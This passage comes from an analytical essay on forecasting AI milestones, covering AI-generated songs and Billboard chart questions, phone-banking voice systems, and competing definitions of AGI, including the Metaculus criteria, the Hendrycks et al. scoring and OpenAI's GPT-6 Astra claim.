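| New angle | met | met for views close to the original | parts of the scene that nobody filmed |
| Voice actor | not met | probably met for short passages | length and style of the passage |
| Artist imitation | not met | probably met | who has to write the song |
| Top 40 | not met | probably met | what "good enough" means |
| Phone banking | not met | unclear | how to measure annoyance |
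| New language | not met | unclear | where the films would come from |

The best candidate for transcription at the time of Levermore's review was Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, more than a year before the median date forecast in the 2016 survey.

Levermore's verdict on the new-angle task is less certain. His table shortens the task to "Generate video from a photograph", which would be easier because it doesn't need a 3D model or a consistent second view. The survey's example is a walk through a house along a very different path from the original video's, possibly through rooms the camera never entered. A video model can fill those rooms with plausible furniture, but the result, though realistic, is then not "the same scene".

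By 2022, Zhang and colleagues thought the voice-actor milestone might be feasible, but they knew of nobody who had tested it. The survey specifies only "a written passage", and performing a chapter of dialogue is much harder than reading a weather report. The makers of the AI film *Gods Don't Give Gifts* used actors for all the voices, which suggests that acting was a weak point for AI in 2026, though they may just have wanted human performances.

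Most early AI imitations of famous artists copied only the voice. *Avoiding an AI-imposed Taylor's Version of all music history* (2024) describes how to make one in Taylor Swift's voice. A program separates the singing in an existing recording from the accompaniment, a model converts the singing into Swift's voice, and the maker recombines the two with a little extra reverb. The melody, words and arrangement come from the original.

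The best-known example with a new song is "Heart on My Sleeve", from April 2023, in which AI made the vocals sound like Drake and The Weeknd. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a new song with AI-generated vocals be streamed over 10 million* (2023), it had 600,000 Spotify streams before the service removed it. Many people enjoyed the imitation, but that doesn't show an experienced listener would have mistaken it for a real release. A voice swap also isn't enough if AI has to write the song. Song generators can now write and sing complete songs, so a well-funded lab could very probably combine that ability with voice imitation within a year. Copyright and publicity rights may stop a lab from doing so, but survey respondents were told to ignore whether a lab would choose to.

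### A hit song and a song good enough to be one

A song can be "good enough to reach the US Top 40" without reaching it. Nearly all good songs by unknown singers miss the chart, while many tracks from a star's new album can enter it in a single week. If the test is whether a song charts, the same recording might therefore pass or fail depending on whose name is on it. A fairer test would play AI songs and recent songs from the lower half of the Top 40 to people who haven't heard any of them, and ask which they prefer.

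Metaculus' *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20 of the Billboard*, a question in the 2026 Astral Codex Ten forecasting contest, requires the real thing: one of the first 20 places on the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart, by the end of 2026. In August 2026, 911 forecasters put the chance at 26%. The probability combines at least three others:

P(top 20) = P(good enough) × P(popular enough, if good enough) × P(Billboard lists it, if popular enough)

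If there is a 95% chance that AI can write such a song and an 80% chance that Billboard would list it, a forecast of 26% implies a 34% chance that the song becomes popular enough. Someone who is certain that AI can write a hit could still forecast 26%. The contest question therefore gives almost no information about the survey's milestone.

The forecast should also fall as fewer charts remain. In August, with about 20 weekly charts left, 26% corresponds to a 1.5% chance per week. If no song has qualified by early December, with four charts left, the same weekly chance gives a forecast of about 6%.

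### How much AI makes an AI song

The answer to the Metaculus question depends a good deal on how its resolution criteria define "AI-created", the term in its title. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave estimates from 5% to 80%, depending on the definition. The commenter wondered whether the term would cover songs that people write and an AI sings, songs whose lyrics an AI drafts and people edit and sing, or songs in which a musician uses a couple of AI-generated loops.

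Other questions show how far apart the definitions can be:

- **Vocals only.** The RAND question counted a new song if AI generated or performed the main vocals. People could write everything.
- **Half of the content.** Manifold's *AI-generated song in Billboard Top 100 by end of 2025?* counted a song if AI generated or "significantly assisted" at least 50% of the melody, lyrics, instruments or vocals. Mixing, mastering and auto-tuning did not count.
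- **Everything.** Manifold's *Will a fully AI-generated song reach Billboard Top 10 by 2027?* allows no human singing, songwriting or production.

Under the 50% rule, an ordinary pop song could qualify if its writers used AI for most of the melody and lyrics. But they would have little reason to admit it, so the market could resolve No even if the event had happened several times. Under the strictest rule, a song wouldn't qualify if a person wrote the lyrics, even if AI did everything else. A practical rule would require AI to generate all the vocals and instruments, allow people to write prompts and lyrics, and count only songs whose makers or label confirm this.

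The forecasts differ accordingly. Improve the News' *Will an AI-Generated Song Chart on the Billboard Hot 100 Before 2027?* collects several of them.

| Target | Forecast | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any place on the Hot 100 in 2025 (Manifold, 50% rule) | 36% | 2025 |
| Any place on the Hot 100 in 2026 (Kalshi, a real-money exchange) | 45% | May 2026 |
| Top 20 before 2027 (Metaculus) | 26% | August 2026 |
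| Number one before 2027 (Manifold) | 13% | June 2026 |

The three forecasts for 2026 are at least in the right order. If they all used the same definition, an AI song on the Hot 100 would have a 58% chance of reaching the top 20 (0.26 / 0.45), and one in the top 20 would have a 50% chance of reaching number one. Both chances seem high for ordinary songs, but they make more sense if forecasters expected a novelty hit that attracts attention because AI made it.

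Manifold's top-ten market is much less useful. Its four answers, one for each half-year of 2026 and 2027, stood at 9%, 23%, 34% and 34%. These add up to 100%, which leaves no chance that the event doesn't happen. The rules also set a deadline of 31 December 2026, but two of the answers are for 2027. The market had only five traders, so nobody had much reason to correct these problems.

### Chart entries and chart rules

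AI songs have done best on specialist charts. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI persona called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an AI-generated track displaced the singer Tyla from first place on Billboard's Afrobeats chart. It adds that automated traffic accounted for an unusual share of both songs' plays, which would mean that their chart positions partly reflected bot activity.

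AI acts can also attract large audiences. Sienna Rose, an artist widely believed to be AI-generated, had millions of streams on Spotify in late 2025. But *Dream machine* argues that AI acts chart and make money, sometimes a lot, without becoming stars. Reaching the Hot 100 takes a much larger audience than reaching a chart of downloads in one genre, because the Hot 100 combines streams, sales and radio play across all genres.

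Billboard's policy may be a separate obstacle. On the Metaculus page, users listed as one factor a November 2025 headline that Billboard had just blocked the first AI song from the Hot 100. They also listed that AI songs reached the middle of the Hot 100 in 2025. Both can be true only if they use different definitions of an AI song. A third factor is YouTube's plan, announced in December 2025, to withdraw its data from Billboard's charts, which could change which songs reach the top 20 even if the music and what people listen to stay the same.

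A forecast of popularity alone could use a stream count, as RAND did with its target of ten million streams on Spotify. This removes Billboard's policy from the question, but it makes bots a bigger problem, and Spotify can still remove a song. A blind listening test measures ability better than stream counts or chart positions do.

Forecasters expect AI to play a larger role in hit songs in the long run. In December 2024, 86 forecasters gave a 65% chance to Metaculus' *By 2050, will at least 25% of Year-End Billboard Hot 100 songs* (2022), which covers songs that AI "primarily" composes. That forecast is compatible with the ceiling for AI acts, because human stars could sing songs that AI has written.

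### Live speech

Phone banking is the survey task closest to live conversation. A developer can build such a service by chaining a speech recogniser that transcribes the caller, a text model that writes an answer, and a synthetic voice that reads it out. A speech-to-speech model instead takes in the sound and generates the spoken reply itself, as Gemini 4 Live and the Qwen-Omni models do in different ways.

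The chain lets the developer use the strongest text model available and replace any part separately, and it gives the bank a written record. But the text model never receives the tone of voice, so "Great, another fee" looks the same whether the caller is pleased or furious. If the recogniser misses the "not" in "do not cancel my card", the text model may have no way to detect the error. A speech-to-speech model has access to the tone, but it may reason less well, especially if its developer built it on an older flagship, as Google did with Gemini 4 Live.

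#### Delay

When a voice system runs its steps one after another, the delays add up. In an invented but plausible example, a system takes 0.5 seconds to be sure the caller has finished, 0.2 to transcribe, 0.4 to start an answer and 0.2 to start speaking, for a total of 1.3 seconds. Developers can shorten this by overlapping the steps. People usually answer each other after about 0.2 seconds. Alibaba's theoretical 0.44 seconds for Qwen3.5-Omni is close to that, but a telephone network would add to it.

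A target for reply delay should limit the slowest replies rather than the average, because callers notice the worst pauses. If 5% of replies take more than two seconds, a call with 20 replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one such delay (1 − 0.95²⁰).

#### Interruption

A system that waits for silence before replying cuts people off if the wait is too short, for example while they look for their account number. If one in ten of a caller's pauses is long enough to trigger an early reply, a caller who pauses five times has a 41% chance of being cut off at least once. Waiting longer reduces this risk but slows every reply.

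The caller may also interrupt the system. It should stop when the caller says "wait, that's the wrong card" and keep talking when the caller says "mm-hm". A target has to measure both, because a system that stops at every sound would score perfectly on stopping but be very frustrating to use.

#### Naturalness

An AI voice can sound human for a single sentence and become monotonous after five minutes, so a test of live speech should use whole calls. Callers could talk to a person or an AI and then guess which it was. With 400 calls, the margin of error on the share of correct guesses is about 5 points. A result of 55% would show that callers are right at most about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

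A question that combines these measures might read:

The question resolves Yes if, before 1 January 2029, a bank or an independent laboratory publishes a test of at least 400 customer calls, with an AI system taking half of them and trained staff the other half, in which:

- the AI starts at least 95% of its replies within one second of the caller's last word, and cuts callers off in no more than 2% of their turns;
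- it stops within half a second for at least 95% of genuine interruptions, and carries on through at least 95% of sounds such as "mm-hm";
- callers guess correctly whether they spoke to an AI in no more than 55% of calls;
- the AI settles at least 95% as many requests as the staff do, and callers' average rating of it is no more than 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale.

The last condition replaces the survey's wording about annoyance. It allows the AI's rating to be slightly lower than the staff's, because otherwise an AI exactly as good as the staff would fail about half the time by chance.

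These rules accept both a chain and a speech-to-speech model. A forecaster who wants to distinguish them could add a test in which actors say the same words in different tones. If the replies don't change with the tone, the system is probably working from a plain transcript. But a system whose replies do change may still be a chain, because a recogniser can add a label such as "angry" to the text.

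## Definitions of general AI that require seeing and hearing

Some forecasts include hearing and speaking among the many abilities a system needs to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Two detailed definitions of AGI require a system to handle both pictures and sound. Yet in September 2026, at the launch of a model that accepts no audio and produces only text, OpenAI's president said he believed AGI had arrived.

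### The Metaculus question

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users when a single AI system would meet four conditions. Manifold's market of the same name copies the rules:

- **Conversation:** The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. Participants can send text, images and audio files, and the judges ask hard questions designed to expose the machine.
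- **Robotics:** With suitable hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
- **Knowledge:** It averages at least 90% on MMLU, the exam benchmark from Steinhardt's forecasts, with at least 75% in every subject.
- **Programming:** It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

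The system also has to be "unified", rather than a set of specialised programs "cobbled together". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report aloud on its progress with the car.

The question resolves if someone demonstrates a system that meets every condition, if a developer credibly states that its system can meet them, or if Barnett and two experts he has chosen decide by majority vote that a system meets them.

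The audio requirement is easier than phone banking in one respect, because participants exchange files, as in a messaging app, and the system doesn't have to reply within a second or cope with interruptions. But the system has to do more than transcribe the files, since a judge could send two recordings of the same sentence and ask which speaker is being sarcastic, or ask the other participant to hum a tune. The rules don't mention video.

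In early December 2026, the median forecast at Metaculus was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. The median was almost the same in February 2025, but in between it moved to a date three and a half years later and then back. In the table, the late October figures come from the page of a related question by Anthony (2020), and the March figure comes from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

| Date of forecast | Median | Quartiles | Wait until the median |
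| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 and April 2038 | 5.1 years |
| 13 October 2025 | October 2033 | | 8.0 years |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 and June 2045 | 7.6 years |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | | 6.5 years |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | | 3.4 years |

Any explanation for these moves is a guess. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the first move and GPT-6 Astra during the second, so forecasters may have found GPT-5 disappointing and the models of 2026 impressive.

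### Which condition will come last

The exam and programming conditions look easiest. The best MMLU score was already close to 90% in 2023, so current models can very probably reach the required 90% average. The minimum of 75% in every subject could be harder to meet, because a benchmark's answer key can contain errors. If 30% of the answers in one subject's key were wrong, a model that knew every right answer would score about 70% in that subject and fail.

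Forecasters seem to have expected conversation not to be the last condition met. On the same day in February 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of February 2029, 14 months before the median for the full set of conditions. The gap was three months at the lower quartile and almost four and a half years at the upper one. This is only weak evidence, because the two questions had different forecasters and may not use identical tests, but it fits the view that if general AI is slow to arrive, the robotics condition will probably be the reason.

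Robots have made progress, and Google has shown Gemini 4 Argon using one to throw away cans. Assembling a model car is harder because it has many small parts that must fit together precisely, and an early mistake can spoil a later step. If the job takes 200 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct errors, it would finish the car without a mistake in only 13% of attempts. However, a single demonstration is enough under the rules, and a laboratory that made ten attempts would have a 76% chance of at least one success. Robotics is therefore the condition most likely to be met last, but it is less demanding than the rules' phrase "general robotic capabilities" suggests.

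The Turing test is the other candidate, partly because companies have little commercial reason to run one. A developer's statement could take the place of a test, and could also settle the question before anyone builds the car in public.

Even a system that meets all four conditions might not convince people that it is AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% in April 2026, though with only seven traders. Its creator decides whether the system that meets the conditions feels general enough to call AGI, and worries that a rigid system that can't develop new abilities for itself could qualify.

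### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper starts from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which uses a century of test results to sort human mental abilities into broad and narrow ones.

The definition has ten areas worth 10 points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. A system with 100 points is an AGI. Testers award the points by hand, sometimes using benchmarks. A model gets 2 points for transcribing clear speech as accurately as people do, which means getting fewer than 5.83% of the words wrong on one standard test. It gets 2 more for matching people on noisier recordings.

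| Area | Ability | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision | perceiving images and clips | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Vision | generating images and short videos | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Vision | visual reasoning | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision | searching a complex picture | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hearing | distinguishing speech sounds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hearing | transcribing speech | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | natural voice and conversation | 3 | 0 | 2 |
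| Hearing | rhythm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hearing | musical judgment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten areas | | 100 | 27 | 57 |

Vision and hearing account for 10 of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4. According to OpenAI's developer page, though, GPT-5 doesn't support audio or output images. Hendrycks and colleagues used GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, a setting in ChatGPT, so the 6 points for hearing and the 2 for generating images most likely came from other models in the app. Without those 8 points, GPT-5's total would be at most 49.

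GPT-4's zero for vision is also debatable. The model accepted images, but Hendrycks and colleagues write that it could not perceive them. They may have scored the version first released to the public, which accepted only text.

### How far a model gets without sound

A model that can't process or produce audio loses all 10 points for hearing. It also loses 2 for remembering sounds, 1 for a memory test that plays sounds and shows pictures at the same time, and 1 for recalling a film two days later:

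100 − 10 − 2 − 1 − 1 = 86

Up to 6 more points depend on tests that use sound in some of their examples, such as recognising a song from its opening words, so a strict tester might stop at 80. A model with the modalities that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra would lose a few more:

| What the model lacks | Further points lost | Highest possible total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audio input and output | 14 | 86 |
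| Image and video output as well | 3 for generating pictures and clips, 1 for editing an image from memory | 82 |
| Video input as well | 2 for perceiving clips, 1 for questions about a long video | 79 |

No model without audio can count as an AGI under this definition. But GPT-5 fell 43 points short of 100, and only about 8 of those points depended on audio. It lost more for storing long-term memories, where it scored zero out of 10.

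When the points are added up, a model that lacks a sense also loses only a modest number of them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide a crippling weakness, and give the example of a model that scores 90 but can't form new memories. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten areas along with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a harsher calculation, a weighted geometric mean. If s is the score on each ability and w its share of the area's points, then:

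area score = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × s₃^w₃ × …

Because the scores are multiplied, a single zero makes the product zero. GPT-5's score for vision falls from 40% to 1.1%, and it stays above zero only because the calculation apparently replaces each zero with a tiny number. Under this rule, a model without hearing would score far below AGI even with full marks for everything else. That may be a fair way to score a machine whose parts all depend on each other, but some abilities, such as proving theorems, don't depend on hearing.

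### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

Brockman stopped short of calling Astra AGI on OpenAI's behalf and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The term once had legal force in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but it no longer does. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term.

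OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). This definition doesn't mention any modality, so Astra isn't ruled out by its lack of audio. The other two definitions do exclude Astra for that reason, at least for the model on its own. Brockman's remark couldn't settle the Metaculus question, because he didn't say that Astra met the question's four conditions.

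Forecasting questions about such claims need careful wording too. In October 2025, the page for Barnett's question also showed a 1% forecast that a major laboratory would claim during 2025 to have developed AGI. The same question about 2026 would now be hard to resolve, because someone would have to decide whether a laboratory president's personal belief counts as a claim by the laboratory.

### Does generality need every modality?

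Much human work uses sight and hearing, such as sitting in meetings, reading diagrams and noticing when a customer sounds worried. Barnett's Turing test therefore lets judges send pictures and recordings. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that weak visual reasoning limits what AI agents can do in complex software, and that following a film takes sight, hearing and working memory together. They consider turning abstract ideas into new pictures a critical part of general intelligence, so they also require image generation, even though people mostly do this in their heads or with tools.

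"A Definition of AGI" also objects to "capability contortions", in which a model uses one strength to cover for a missing ability. The main example is a model that relies on a huge context window because it can't store long-term memories. This works for a while, but it takes more and more computation and fails on jobs that build up context over weeks. A text model that relies on transcripts because it can't hear is also covering for a missing ability, although the paper's own scoring of GPT-5 seems to give credit for that.

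Brockman's view of agents supports the opposite conclusion. According to Franzen, he argues that the interface people use for software is already general, so an agent that can handle pixels, a keyboard and a mouse doesn't need a special connection to each program. Brockman was talking about spreadsheets and web forms, but the argument extends to sound, because an agent that can use any program can also use a speech recogniser or call another model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* states the claim broadly: "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you."

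"Anything" was an exaggeration, since OpenAI reported that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. But OpenAI's launch video supports the point about sound. In it, employees used only their voices to have Astra turn a yellow circle into a rocket ship and then a 3D game. Other software presumably converted their speech to text, so Astra could do the work without hearing them.

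This works as long as someone has already built the right tool. A mechanic can notice an unfamiliar rattle in an engine and work out what is loose. An agent that hears only through a speech recogniser would get an empty transcript, and might not realise it had missed anything. Generality is largely about coping with what nobody planned for, so this is a good reason to test hearing, but not to require that a single network do it if the system as a whole can diagnose the rattle.

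A well-educated adult who has been deaf from birth would also lose most of the same 14 points, but nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". One could leave out hearing for a similar reason, though they would probably reply that they are testing what a system does with a sound after the microphone picks it up.

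A definition can also require hearing without naming it. If a system has to outperform people at a share T of all work, and a share h of that work needs hearing, a system that can't hear has to succeed at this much of the rest:

T / (1 − h)

Suppose that h, the share of work that requires hearing, is 25%. OpenAI's "most" means just over half, so a system that can't hear would qualify by outperforming people at about 67% of the remaining work. The experts and skilled forecasters on the LEAP panel use a much higher threshold. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that their AGI has to beat the top tenth of human experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. With the same h, a system that can't hear would have to do this at 120% of the remaining work, which is impossible. It could meet the LEAP definition only if no more than a tenth of non-physical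 work required hearing, or if tools made up for its lack of hearing.

The LEAP panel's median date for AGI, from a survey in April and May 2026, was 2050. In March, Metaculus' median was September 2032, for a definition that requires an AI to work with sound, pictures and a robot. Different people made the two forecasts, but the gap of more than 17 years suggests that how much work an AI must do well affects the date far more than whether the definition lists the senses it needs.
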